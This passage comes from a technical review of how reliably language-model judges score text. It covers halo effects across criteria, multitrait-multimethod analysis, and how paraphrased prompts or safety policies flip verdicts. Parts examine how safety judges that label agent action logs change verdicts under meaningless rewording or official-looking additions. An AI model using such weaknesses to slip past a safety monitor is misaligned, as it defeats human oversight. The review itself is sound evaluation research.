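- different criteria under different framings, such as accuracy under A with tone under B.

Each criterion's correlations with itself across framings have to be clearly above zero and large enough to be useful. They also have to exceed the correlations between different criteria under different framings, since those pairs of scores share neither a criterion nor a prompt. The hardest condition is that they exceed the correlations between different criteria under the same framing, which requires that sharing a criterion raise the correlation more than sharing a prompt does. With three or more criteria, the correlations between them should also follow the same pattern under every framing. For example, if accuracy correlates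 more strongly with completeness than with tone under framing A, it should do so under framing B too.

### Two invented matrices

In this matrix, the two criteria stay separate.

| | Accuracy, A | Tone, A | Accuracy, B | Tone, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, A | – | | | |
| Tone, A | 0.30 | – | | |
| Accuracy, B | 0.80 | 0.22 | – | |
| Tone, B | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.28 | – |

Letters with high accuracy scores under framing A usually have high accuracy scores under framing B (a correlation of 0.80), and the same is true of tone (0.75). Accurate letters tend to have a slightly better tone, but a letter's accuracy score predicts its tone score poorly, whether both scores come from the same framing (0.30 and 0.28) or from different framings (0.24 and 0.22).

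The next matrix fails.

| | Accuracy, A | Tone, A | Accuracy, B | Tone, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, A | – | | | |
| Tone, A | 0.85 | – | | |
| Accuracy, B | 0.45 | 0.36 | – | |
| Tone, B | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.82 | – |

Here, a letter's accuracy score under A correlates much more strongly with its tone score under A (0.85) than with its accuracy score under B (0.45). Accuracy and tone are also closely correlated under B (0.82). Across framings, each criterion correlates with itself (0.45 and 0.40) only slightly more than with the other criterion (0.38 and 0.36). If the firm sends back letters for poor tone, framing A will mostly pick out the letters that it also marks down for accuracy, and framing B will pick out a rather different set.

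The firm should run framing A twice before attributing the 0.45 correlation to the change in framing. If the two sets of accuracy scores correlate at 0.95, the change in framing caused most of the disagreement. If they correlate at only 0.50, most of it is randomness that would have occurred anyway. Psychologists usually print each score's reliability on the diagonal of the matrix for this reason. The 0.85 correlation between accuracy and tone doesn't rule out such randomness when the judge gives both scores in one reply, because a chance impression in that reply can raise or lower both.

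### Trait variance, method variance and the HTMT ratio

A factor model can turn these comparisons into shares of variance. A simple version adds a framing effect to the model from the previous section:

score = a × criterion + b × framing effect + error.

The framing effect is an overall liking for an answer that arises under one framing and spreads to every criterion scored there. Suppose that all the variables have a variance of 1, that the framing effects are unrelated to each other and to the criteria, and that accuracy and tone correlate at r. The model then predicts a correlation of a² for the same criterion under different framings, a²r for different criteria under different framings, and a²r + b² for different criteria under the same framing. Averaging each kind of correlation in the two matrices gives these results:

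| | Sound matrix | Failing matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from the criterion (a²) | 77.5% | 42.5% |
| Variance from the framing effect (b²) | 6.0% | 46.5% |
| Variance from error | 16.5% | 11.0% |
| Correlation between the criteria (r) | 0.30 | 0.87 |

In the failing matrix, the framing effect accounts for more of the variance than the criterion does. The value of r also shows, more clearly than the matrix itself, that even the part of the scores that survives a change of framing hardly distinguishes accuracy from tone. This may be because accurate letters do have a better tone, or because the judge scores certain letters higher on every criterion under any framing. The model can't distinguish between these explanations.

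Models that give each score its own loadings need a larger matrix. With two criteria and two framings, such a model has ten unknowns (eight loadings, one correlation between the criteria and one between the framing effects), but the matrix contains only six correlations. With three criteria and three framings, the model has 24 unknowns and the matrix contains 36 correlations.

The heterotrait-monotrait ratio, or HTMT, is a shortcut that needs no model. It divides the average correlation between measures of different traits by the typical correlation between measures of the same trait. For accuracy and tone,

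HTMT = mean correlation between accuracy and tone / √(accuracy with accuracy × tone with tone).

The sound matrix gives a ratio of 0.26 / √(0.80 × 0.75), or 0.34. The failing one gives 0.60 / √(0.45 × 0.40), or 1.42. By convention, a ratio above 0.85 means the measures overlap too much. Leaving out the correlations within a framing lowers the ratios to 0.30 and 0.87, which match r in the table. The failing matrix still exceeds the limit.

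### Summaries and their raters

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, applied the matrix to machine-written summaries as part of a framework called MetricEval. They used the SummEval dataset, in which three experts rated 1,700 summaries from 17 systems for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The three methods were the experts' pooled ratings, G-Eval running on GPT-3.5, and G-Eval running on GPT-4. G-Eval is a judge with a separate prompt for each criterion. The table averages their published rank correlations, which compare the 17 systems' scores.

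| Methods compared | Same criterion | Different criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and GPT-3.5 judge | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Experts and GPT-4 judge | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5 judge and GPT-4 judge | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Whether two scores were for the same criterion made almost no difference to how well they agreed. Scores for different criteria correlated at 0.52 on average within the experts' ratings, but at 0.73 within the GPT-3.5 judge's and 0.71 within the GPT-4 judge's. The GPT-4 judge's coherence scores correlated at 0.65 with the experts' coherence ratings, but at 0.75 with each of their fluency and relevance ratings. The GPT-4 judge's coherence and relevance scores correlated with each other at 0.90.

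Campbell and Fiske require the correlation between two methods' measures of the same criterion to exceed every correlation that either measure has with a different criterion under the other method. Only 2 of the 12 same-criterion correlations in this matrix meet this requirement. In the matrix Xiao and colleagues built from the three experts' individual ratings, 8 of 12 passed, and three of the four failures concerned fluency. With only 17 systems, chance could explain some of the narrow failures, but it less easily explains the judges' much weaker results.

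The experts also had trouble separating the criteria. A factor model with one factor per criterion fitted their ratings almost perfectly (a CFI of 0.999), but its coherence and relevance factors correlated at 0.86, so the good fit didn't mean that the four criteria were well separated. Xiao and colleagues advise checking whether the two definitions really differ, whether the annotators' guidelines make the difference clear, and whether the test set contains summaries that are good on one criterion and bad on the other.

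### Arena-Hard Auto

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) found even less separation between criteria on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark built from 500 difficult chatbot queries. Four judges compared each model's answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict in the same reply. Averaged over the judges, the rank correlation exceeded 0.93 for most pairs of criteria.

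The rubric itself encourages some of this overlap. The prompt includes the statement that short answers typically score higher on correctness, and an almost identical statement about conciseness. It also counts following style and formatting instructions as part of correctness. A judge that followed the prompt exactly would therefore give related scores on criteria that sound separate.

Feuer and colleagues also tested whether the overall verdicts followed from the five criteria. They fitted a regression that predicted each verdict from the five scores, then a second version that allowed curves and interactions. The variance that neither could explain ranged widely:

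| Judge | Unexplained without reasoning | Unexplained with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 87–91% | 71% |
| QwQ-32B | 60–61% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% | not tested |

The regression results are compatible with the high correlations if the correlations describe models' average scores and the regressions describe single verdicts. Otherwise the two would conflict, because a verdict based on five nearly identical scores should be easy to predict, however the judge weights them. Average scores can correlate strongly across models even when individual verdicts are erratic. Consistent with this explanation, the paper found that the criteria explained 99.8 percent of the variance after conversion into Elo-style ratings, which summarise many comparisons per model.

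Some of the unexplained variance also comes from sources other than inconsistency. The prompt told the judge to choose weights to suit each task, and a regression with one set of weights leaves legitimate changes in weight unexplained. DeepSeek-R1-32B also gave no usable score in 13 percent of cases with one of the two groups of models in this analysis, and in 17 percent with the other. The researchers recorded these cases as "no preference" by default, which weakens any link between criteria and verdicts. GPT-4o-mini almost never failed in this way.

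Feuer and colleagues had correctness, conciseness and style scored separately to test whether asking for all the scores in one reply had caused the problem. The scores changed greatly, but the ranking of the models largely held. They conclude that joint scoring did not cause the failures. The check is too weak to support that conclusion, because they report no correlations between the separately scored criteria. We would expect a stable ranking if halo persisted in separate calls, but also if some models were simply better than others.

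### The objection that good answers are good at everything

A judge's scores on different criteria should correlate highly if the criteria really do go together. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, point out that in HelpSteer2, a widely used set of human ratings of chatbot answers, correctness correlates with overall helpfulness at 0.94. A judge that reproduced those ratings perfectly would seem unable to tell the two apart. However, the human raters may also have let one impression affect both ratings, so the 0.94 doesn't settle how closely the qualities are related in the answers themselves.

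The choice of answers can create a strong correlation too. The high correlations on Arena-Hard Auto came from models ranging from OPT-125m, a tiny model from 2022, to a version of GPT-4. In an invented example, accuracy and tone are uncorrelated within a weak model's answers and within a strong model's, and each has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The strong model averages 4 points higher on both criteria. Pooling equal numbers of answers from the two models produces a correlation of 0.80 between accuracy and tone. A tester can remove this effect by calculating the correlations separately for each model.

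The matrix addresses part of the objection. If accurate letters really have a better tone, accuracy scores under A should correlate with tone scores under B about as strongly as with tone scores under A. In the failing matrix the correlation drops from 0.85 to 0.38, so most of the 0.85 must come from the shared framing. But if a judge had a general bias toward the same letters under every framing, the correlation would not drop, and this halo effect would look like a real relation between the criteria.

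Editing the answers avoids this problem, because an edit can damage one quality without changing the others. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, had GPT-4 make 18 kinds of edit to each of 1,000 texts, mostly summaries and paraphrases. They then compared a judge's scores before and after each edit. Human annotators judged which criteria the edits in a sample should affect, and under the most detailed definitions their judgments matched the researchers' expectations 94.4 percent of the time. The table gives the average fall in GPT-3.5's scores on a five-point scale for three of the edits.

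| Edit | Grammaticality | Coherence | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| Add facts that conflict with the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.68 |
| Put the sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Each edit should have lowered mainly one of these scores. Instead, a false fact lowered a text's grammar score by almost three points, and lowered its coherence score nearly twenty times as much as scrambling its sentences did. This can't reflect a real relation between the qualities, since the edited text was as grammatical as before.

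The judge's interpretation of the definitions explains little of its confusion between criteria. When Hu and colleagues removed the criterion from the prompt, the judge's scores still changed sharply in response to bad grammar and contradictions, as if these counted toward quality by default. Shorter definitions made the scores on different criteria more alike. Telling the judge to consider only the stated criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. GPT-4 detected relevant damage better than GPT-3.5 but was also more affected by irrelevant damage, while Prometheus, an open model trained for evaluation, barely distinguished the criteria. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may do better. Repeating the test on them would require only edited answers and a few prompts.

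### Halo in judges and in people

Human raters also show halo, so the essay-grading audit *LLM Judges as Raters* examined whether judges show more of it than trained people do. Correlations between raw sub-scores aren't enough to tell, because good writers tend to do well on everything. In the audit, these correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 for the judges, and from 0.54 to 0.74 for trained raters on a different set of essays.

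The audit instead fitted a many-facet Rasch model and looked at the residuals, the differences between the actual sub-scores and those the model predicted. If the essays a judge scores higher than predicted for grammar also tend to be the ones it scores higher than predicted for argument, the residuals for the two criteria correlate. The audit measures halo as the average of these correlations over all pairs of criteria.

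The preregistered comparison suggested that judges had more halo. Twelve judges averaged 0.264 on Portuguese essays, against 0.148 for trained raters of English essays. The gap only just exceeded the 0.10 that the protocol required, and the two groups had rated different essays in different languages with different rubrics. Eleven of the judges then scored the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, with these results:

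| English essay set | Halo of judges, range (median) | Halo of the two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 (0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 (0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more affected human on either set. The comparison had reversed, but the audit still leaves the question open, partly because its author ordered the second test after seeing the result of the first, and might not have ordered it if the original prediction had clearly failed.

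Another reason to doubt the reversal is that the human raters' halo depended on whose scores the model included. It was between 0.00 and 0.26 with only the humans' scores, but between 0.36 and 0.59 when the judges' scores were added, even though the humans' ratings hadn't changed. This is likely because the model estimates an essay's quality from everyone's scores together. When it includes only the two humans, their scores alone determine that estimate. Among eleven judges they are a small minority, so the model treats anything that both humans see and the judges miss as a deviation, which affects all of a human's sub-scores. The joint analysis may therefore exaggerate the humans' halo and make the judges look better than they are.

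The audit's most useful result for framing comes from comparing judges with themselves rather than with people. Six of the cheaper judges scored 125 Portuguese essays again, with a separate call for each of the five criteria. Their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges showed a drop. The essays and criteria were the same, so the layout of the request affected how separate the criteria were. Some of the fall may only reflect the random variation that scores share when they come from the same reply. Developers who intend to use the sub-scores individually still have a reason to score each criterion in a separate call.

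### Agreement between methods that resemble each other

A high correlation between methods supports convergent validity only if the methods are independent. Two thermometers from the same faulty batch can agree on the wrong temperature. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports a possible case of such shared error among language models. The study measured five traits of 25 models in three ways. The models answered a questionnaire about their own habits, 151 people rated samples of their replies, and three judges also rated samples.

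Averaged over the traits, people's and judges' ratings correlated at 0.51, while self-reports correlated at only 0.09 with people's ratings and 0.13 with judges'. The exception was responsiveness, or how well a model adapts to and engages with its users, where self-reports correlated at 0.53 with judges' ratings but at 0.18 with people's. Language models may share an idea of a good assistant, which would influence how they describe themselves and rate others. A developer who validated the questionnaire against the judges alone would have thought it worked for responsiveness.

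The evidence for such a shared influence is thin. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 has a p-value of 0.04, with no correction for having looked at five traits. Contreras also checked whether a single trait could account for all three methods. Let a, b and c be the loadings of the self-reports, the judges and the people on that trait. The three correlations are then ab, bc and ac, and because b² can't exceed 1,

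ac ≥ ab²c = (ab)(bc).

The correlation between self-reports and people should therefore be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The actual correlation is 0.18, but with only 25 models the shortfall could easily be due to chance.

Rao and Callison-Burch provide more consistent evidence that judges agree with each other for reasons that people don't share. They compared three language models and Jev, a classifier-like model that returns only probabilities, on seven sets of texts with graded human ratings. On every set, the four judges agreed with each other better than with the human labels. Average agreement ranged from 0.38 to 0.70 between judges, and from 0.18 to 0.53 between judges and labels. The pattern held whether the language models read the whole rubric at once or one criterion at a time. Noisy labels could produce this pattern, as could the judges' shared tendency to give lower ratings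 than people. But a second judge is a weaker check on the first than their agreement suggests.

The problem is worse for framings because two paraphrases of a prompt, given to the same model, have almost everything in common. Even a correlation of 0.95 between their accuracy scores is therefore weak evidence of convergent validity.

### A matrix with framings as the methods

No published study appears to have filled in a complete matrix for a judge, with criteria as the traits and framings as the methods. The nearest examples measure traits of the model under evaluation instead. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) used two personality questionnaires as the methods, with models in place of human respondents. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a matrix with paraphrasing, translation and assigned personas as the methods, but its cells contain measures of how much the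 model's answers change rather than correlations between traits.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applies Campbell and Fiske's conditions in full to language models that simulate users with set personalities. It reports 360 tests across six traits and three pairs of methods. The correlation between two measures of the same trait was above zero in 99 percent of the tests. It exceeded the correlations between different traits in 79 percent of tests when the methods also differed, and in 71 percent when the method was the same. The average same-trait correlation was 0.73, but the failures were concentrated in a few traits. Respectfulness met all three conditions every time, whereas the same-trait correlation for creative imagination exceeded the correlations with other traits measured by the same method in only 18 percent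 of its tests. A good average across a judge's rubric could likewise hide a bad criterion.

Data for a matrix of framings already exist. Choi and colleagues had each judge score the SummEval summaries on four criteria under four versions of a prompt. These 16 scores per summary would give 120 correlations for each judge: 24 for the same criterion under different versions, 24 for different criteria under the same version, and 72 for pairs that share neither. The essay audit scored 250 Portuguese essays on five criteria under both an original and a paraphrased rubric, but used the scores only to check the judges' severity.

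The framings in both datasets are similar, so agreement across them is easy to achieve. A harder test would include a translated prompt or a separate call for each criterion. It would also need two runs of every framing, to show how much disagreement is random, and answers that do well on one criterion but badly on another, such as letters that are accurate but rude or polite but wrong.

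## Rewording the instruction

A judge can give different verdicts on an identical prompt, even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from a model's replies. So when a verdict changes after a synonym swap, the swap may not be the cause.

Weng and colleagues therefore report the excess flip rate:

excess flip rate = P(verdict differs after rewording) − P(verdict differs on an identical rerun).

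Subtracting the rate at which verdicts change on a rerun of the same prompt can reverse a comparison between judges. In their experiment, equivalent rewrites of a safety policy changed about 7.9 percent of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts and 4.3 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's, which makes GPT-5.4-mini look less stable. But rerunning the original prompt changed 6.8 percent of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts and only 0.7 percent of Haiku's. The difference is 1.1 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 3.6 points for Haiku.

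A low excess is weak evidence of stability when the judge is noisy. Suppose a judge returns "unsafe" on the log of an agent's actions with probability p under the original policy and q under the rewrite, and that the runs are independent. The flip rate is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), and the rerun rate is 2p(1 − p). The excess is then

(q − p)(1 − 2p).

If p, the chance of "unsafe" under the original wording, is 0.5, the flip rate equals the rerun rate and the excess is zero, however much the rewrite changes that chance. If the rewrite raises the chance from 0.6 to 0.9, the flip rate is 42 percent and the rerun rate is 48 percent, so the excess is −6 points even though the model has become much less lenient.

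Rerunning the reworded prompt too and subtracting the average of the two rerun rates gives an excess of (p − q)², which is never negative and is 9 points in the example. This still shrinks small effects. A rewording that changes the chance of "unsafe" by 10 points on every log produces an excess of only 1 point. Weng and colleagues reran only the original policy, which may help explain why some of their results are negative.

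### Safety policies in other words

Weng and colleagues wrote a policy with six grounds for an "unsafe" verdict, such as helping with illegal activity or sharing user data without authorization. A language model that was not among the judges then rewrote it. On the first attempt, 97 percent of the rewrites meant to be equivalent passed the three annotators' check. The logs came from two public collections with human labels, 300 from ASSEBench and 200 from R-Judge. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500, and the other judges had between 200 and 245 usable logs each.

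The table gives excess flip rates in percentage points for three kinds of equivalent rewrite, with the rerun rate in the last column.

| Judge | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions moved to the front | All three | Rerun rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 6.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
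| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 6.3 |

The paper's abstract gives the largest effect as 9.1 percent, for DeepSeek when exceptions were moved to the front (95 percent interval 3.2 to 14.6). But the results table lists a larger effect, 10.4 percent for Gemini when the sentence structure changed.

Some rewrites may differ in meaning from the originals even though they were unanimously certified. In the paper's example of a synonym rewrite, a clause that forbids sharing private information "without verified authorization" becomes one that forbids disclosing confidential data "without confirmed consent". A court order can authorize a disclosure that nobody consented to, so the two clauses can require different verdicts. This probably changes the overall result little, because synonyms had the smallest effect on every judge.

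GPT-5.6-sol, by far the strongest of the five models, showed no excess flips. This is encouraging, but its rerun rate of 6.3 percent means that some of its verdicts were close to 50/50, and the excess flip rate is poor at detecting wording effects on such verdicts.

Its result also comes from a single policy. When Weng and colleagues tested the other four judges on a policy with a different structure, GPT-5.4-mini went from the most stable of the four to the least, with its excess rising from 1.1 to 6.1 points, while Haiku's fell from 3.6 to 0.5. A developer therefore can't assume that a published stability ranking of judges holds for another policy. The judges also tended to flip on different logs. For every pair of judges, both flipped on fewer than a fifth of the logs on which at least one did.

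Adding a version number and a review note to the policy, which had no bearing on the rule, still changed between 2.5 and 10.5 percent of verdicts, before subtracting rerun noise. All seven of Haiku's changes and nine of DeepSeek's ten went from "safe" to "unsafe". Weng and colleagues suggest that the official-looking text made the policy seem stricter.

### When the threshold really changes

A judge that ignored the policy would have no excess flips, so Weng and colleagues also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. The strict version included phrases such as "no exceptions" and an instruction to choose "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient version covered the same risks but included an instruction to lean toward "safe" in borderline cases. Across the five judges, between 32 and 71 percent of verdicts changed, and all but one of the 516 changes went from "unsafe" to "safe".

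The paper concludes that judges react to real and meaningless changes "with comparable strength", but its figures don't support this. With rerun noise subtracted, the lenient policy changed more than three times as many of Gemini's verdicts as the most disruptive equivalent rewrite did. For the other three small judges, the ratio was between about 5 and 20.

The near-perfect direction is also weaker evidence than it seems. ASSEBench's annotators labelled each log under their own strict and lenient standards, and Weng and colleagues called a log clear if the two labels matched. Loosening the standard therefore didn't change the human verdict on clear logs, but the four small judges changed between 30 and 68 percent of their verdicts on these logs. The lenient policy may have been looser than the annotators' lenient standard. If it wasn't, the judges changed their verdicts in the right direction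 but changed far too many.

Clear logs also matter for the equivalent rewrites, because a changed verdict on a clear log can't be excused as a close call. Weng and colleagues report that 18 to 43 percent of all flips in the four small judges were on clear logs under equivalent rewrites. This share includes flips due to rerun noise and depends on the mix of logs and rewrites. Three of the five main kinds of rewrite were equivalent, and two thirds of DeepSeek's ASSEBench logs were clear, so random flips would fall in this category 40 percent of the time (3/5 × 2/3). DeepSeek's actual share was 43 percent. For GPT-5.4-mini, random flips would give 30 percent, and the actual share was 18 percent.

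GPT-5.6-sol illustrates the problem. Equivalent rewrites changed its verdicts no more often than reruns did, yet 31 percent of its flips fell in this category. Weng and colleagues treat the 31 percent as a remaining failure, which lowers the judge's Policy Invariance Score, their summary measure from 0 to 1, to 0.54, below GPT-5.4-mini's 0.70. Rerun noise alone could account for those flips.

The excess flip rate on clear logs alone is better evidence. It was 2.7 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3 for Haiku, 3.7 for DeepSeek and 6.5 for Gemini, and all four intervals excluded zero. These figures are close to those for all logs, so wording affected clear cases about as often as ambiguous ones.

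A flip on a clear log may correct a mistake. In one of the paper's examples, an agent rightly refused an illegal request, and the judge labeled the log "unsafe" on every run. It returned "safe" only after the exception was moved to the front of the policy.

### Twenty-five judges and two wordings

*JudgeSense* covers more judges and more ordinary tasks. For each of its 880 items, the judge decides whether a statement is true (factuality), rates how well a summary holds together from 1 to 5 (coherence), picks which of two passages better answers a query (relevance), or picks the better of two chatbot answers (preference). Each judge saw every item four times, twice under each of two wordings. In one factuality pair, the judge answers yes or no to whether a statement is "factually correct" under one wording and "accurate" under the other.

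The benchmark subtracts the judge's agreement with itself from its agreement across wordings. Reversing the sign gives an excess flip rate, shown here in percentage points. The averages leave out any result where a judge agreed with itself less than 90 percent of the time.

| Task | Judges | Average excess | Standard error | Reliably above 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | 18.1 | 2.6 | Yes |
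| Factuality | 24 | 5.7 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Preference | 20 | 4.5 | 1.2 | Not established |
| Relevance | 24 | 3.4 | 1.0 | Not established |

The researchers chose 2 points as the smallest effect that would matter in practice, though only after seeing the first judge's results. All four tasks pass that threshold if the judges are treated as independent. But seven of the 25 judges came from one vendor, and models from the same vendor share training data and methods. Grouping the judges by vendor makes the standard errors about one and a half times as large, and the claims about preference and relevance then fail. The weaker claim that rewording has some effect holds for all four tasks, but it is not very informative, because the excess is above zero whenever two prompts lead to even slightly different distributions of replies.

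An earlier version of the benchmark, which tested three judges from one vendor, concluded that the task matters more than the choice of judge. The researchers withdrew that claim after the pattern disappeared with 25 judges. On coherence, the excess ranged from 6.2 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 33.2 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Size didn't predict stability in Qwen3, the only model family that allowed a comparison. Its three models, from smallest to largest, had excesses of 3.2, 0.4 and 3.6 points on relevance.

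Much of the coherence result comes from the five-point scale, which gives a verdict more ways to change. When the researchers merged ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the average excess fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Most disagreements on the full scale were also by only one point. Such changes matter less to a developer who averages coherence ratings over many summaries than to one who sends back every summary rated below 4.

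The benchmark also shows how noise hides the effects of wording. The researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 again inside an agent harness, software that sent the items in batches of fifty and did not let them control the temperature. On coherence, Haiku's agreement with itself fell from 99.8 to 68.4 percent, and its agreement across wordings fell from 79.2 to 56.0 percent. Because self-agreement fell further, the excess shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points. *JudgeSense* recommends measuring stability in the same setup that will run the judge, and not interpreting a small excess when the judge rarely agrees with itself.

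The main gap in the evidence is that no person or independent model checked whether the two instructions in each pair call for the same judgment. An automatic audit confirmed only that both allow the same answers and are phrased in the same direction. Some of the changed ratings could therefore be correct responses to a slightly different question. The 880 items use only forty pairs, which the researchers publish in full. The sample also includes no OpenAI models and few of the largest models from other companies.

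### Five versions of every prompt

The largest instability appears in the study by Subasic and colleagues. They combined 12 datasets with six families of judge prompt, which gave 33 usable combinations. Five models judged each combination with the original prompt and four paraphrases, for a total of 825 conditions. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

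Five runs of an identical prompt at a temperature close to zero gave a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, average kappa fell to 0.40 in the breakdown by task and model, though the paper gives the average as 0.24 elsewhere. Agreement was highest on whether an answer followed from the evidence supplied (0.69) and lowest on the overall quality of a dialogue (0.26). Raising the temperature to 0.7 with the prompt fixed lowered kappa to 0.39, so sampling noise at an ordinary temperature can reduce agreement as much as rewording the prompt.

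Subasic and colleagues also gave the paraphrased instructions to ten human annotators, who reached a kappa of 0.80. They conclude that the judges were far less consistent than people. The size of the gap depends on the statistic, since the same human ratings scored only 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement. Most of the judges' results were still below 0.63.

Several differences in design help explain why these results look so much worse than Weng and colleagues'. The paraphrases were looser. When annotators were asked whether two prompts required the same task, their average rating was 76 out of 100, whereas Weng and colleagues required unanimous agreement on six properties. Many of the tasks used scales with 5 or 10 points, and ordinary kappa counts a 7 and an 8 as a complete disagreement. The judges were also older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. To argue that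 newer models have the same problem, Subasic and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with GPT-5.1's, but that measures how well the two models agree, not whether GPT-5.1's scores stay stable when the wording changes.

Rewording the prompt sometimes changed which model ranked first. When the same judge ranked four models using five prompts, 43 percent of rank positions on SQuAD, a set of factual questions, differed between prompts. The ranking on one set of dialogues never changed. Correctness verdicts are usually more consistent than quality ratings, yet the ranking was less stable on the more objective task, possibly because the four models were nearly tied on SQuAD. Each ranking used only 100 answers per task, so a few changed verdicts could reorder models with similar scores.

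### Combining the verdicts

No wording was reliably the best. The prompts that researchers normally use ranked third or fourth out of five in correlation with human ratings, but their correlations were at most 0.02 below that of the best paraphrase. Subasic and colleagues therefore tried combining the five verdicts. The table shows correlations with human ratings on the three datasets with public ratings.

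| Method | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt alone | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Average of five | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Score given by more than half, other items dropped | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Score given by more than half, otherwise the average | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Subasic and colleagues favor keeping only the scores that more than half the prompts agree on. This rule has an unfair advantage because it drops the items on which the prompts disagree, which are probably harder to judge. On scales with more than two points, only 59 percent of items had such a majority. When the method has to score every item, it beats a plain average on Upheld but does worse on the other two datasets.

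Averaging across the different wordings improved on the default prompt in every case. It is unclear whether the variety in wording caused the improvement, because Subasic and colleagues never compared it with averaging five samples from a single prompt. They acknowledge that the gains may partly come from judging repeatedly.

To avoid making five calls for every item, they also trained a small classifier to predict when the first verdict would match the consensus. They calculate that this cuts the average from five calls to two, but they apply the classifier's 69 percent success rate on stable items to all items. On scales with more than two points, the first verdict matched the consensus only 44 percent of the time, and the classifier correctly sends about 85 percent of the other items for more calls. With these rates, the average is about three calls, a saving of 40 percent instead of 60.

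### Asking the opposite question

Reversing the polarity of the instruction changes "Is this text toxic?" to "Is this text non-toxic?" The correct reply reverses, but the verdict on the text should stay the same. Failing this test is different from changing the verdict when a word is replaced with a synonym, because the judge has to process a negation.

An early version of *JudgeSense* mixed questions about whether a response was accurate with questions about whether it contained errors, then compared the raw replies. A judge that answered both correctly gave opposite replies, so it counted as inconsistent. The researchers noticed the mistake because every judge had nearly the same flip rate, which suggested that the benchmark was causing the flips.

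Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, ran the test with correct scoring. They asked 14 judges whether a property P held and, separately, whether not-P held. The properties were the truthfulness of an answer, the toxicity of a text, the grammatical correctness of a sentence, and whether a response gave real help toward a forbidden goal. A judge that answered "yes" to both questions, or "no" to both, was inconsistent on that item. Some of the results, in percent:

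| Judge | Truthfulness | Forbidden help | Toxicity | Grammar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8 | 12.7 | 70.9 | 4.3 | 26.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4 | 80.1 | 34.2 | 91.6 | 66.3 |

A judge that guessed at random would be inconsistent half the time. The smallest Llama did worse, so it tended to give the same reply regardless of the question. Qwen 2.5 14B did this mainly on toxicity, so a developer who tested it only on grammar would have missed the problem.

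Hwang and colleagues conclude that all 14 judges are susceptible to framing. That is clear for the small models but less clear for the best ones, because the study doesn't report, alongside these results, how often verdicts change when the same prompt is rerun. Weng and colleagues found that two of OpenAI's models changed more than 6 percent of their verdicts on such reruns. Their task was different, but noise of that size could account for all of GPT-5's inconsistency.

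The study also measured whether judges lean toward "yes". A perfectly consistent judge answers "yes" to half of the questions, since each item appears in both forms. The Llama judges leaned toward "yes" by 0.2 to 2.4 points, and OpenAI's models leaned toward "no" by 0.6 to 1.4 points. A judge can be inconsistent more often than its lean suggests. For example, a judge that answers "yes" twice on 6 items in 100 and "no" twice on 2 is inconsistent on 8 percent of items, but it answers "yes" only 52 percent of the time.

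For a safety check, the direction of the bias matters more than its size. A judge biased toward answering "yes" will flag too many texts when the question is "Is this toxic?" and too few when the question is "Is this non-toxic?" Asking both questions doubles the cost, but it lets the developer send contradictory verdicts to a person.

### The greatest thing and the worst thing

A related experiment reversed the question put to the answering model instead of the instruction to the judge. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied ten openly available reward models of the classic kind, which use no written criterion. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", they supplied every token (a word, piece of a word or symbol) in each model's vocabulary as an answer. There were about 128,000 answers for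 the models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. They then repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

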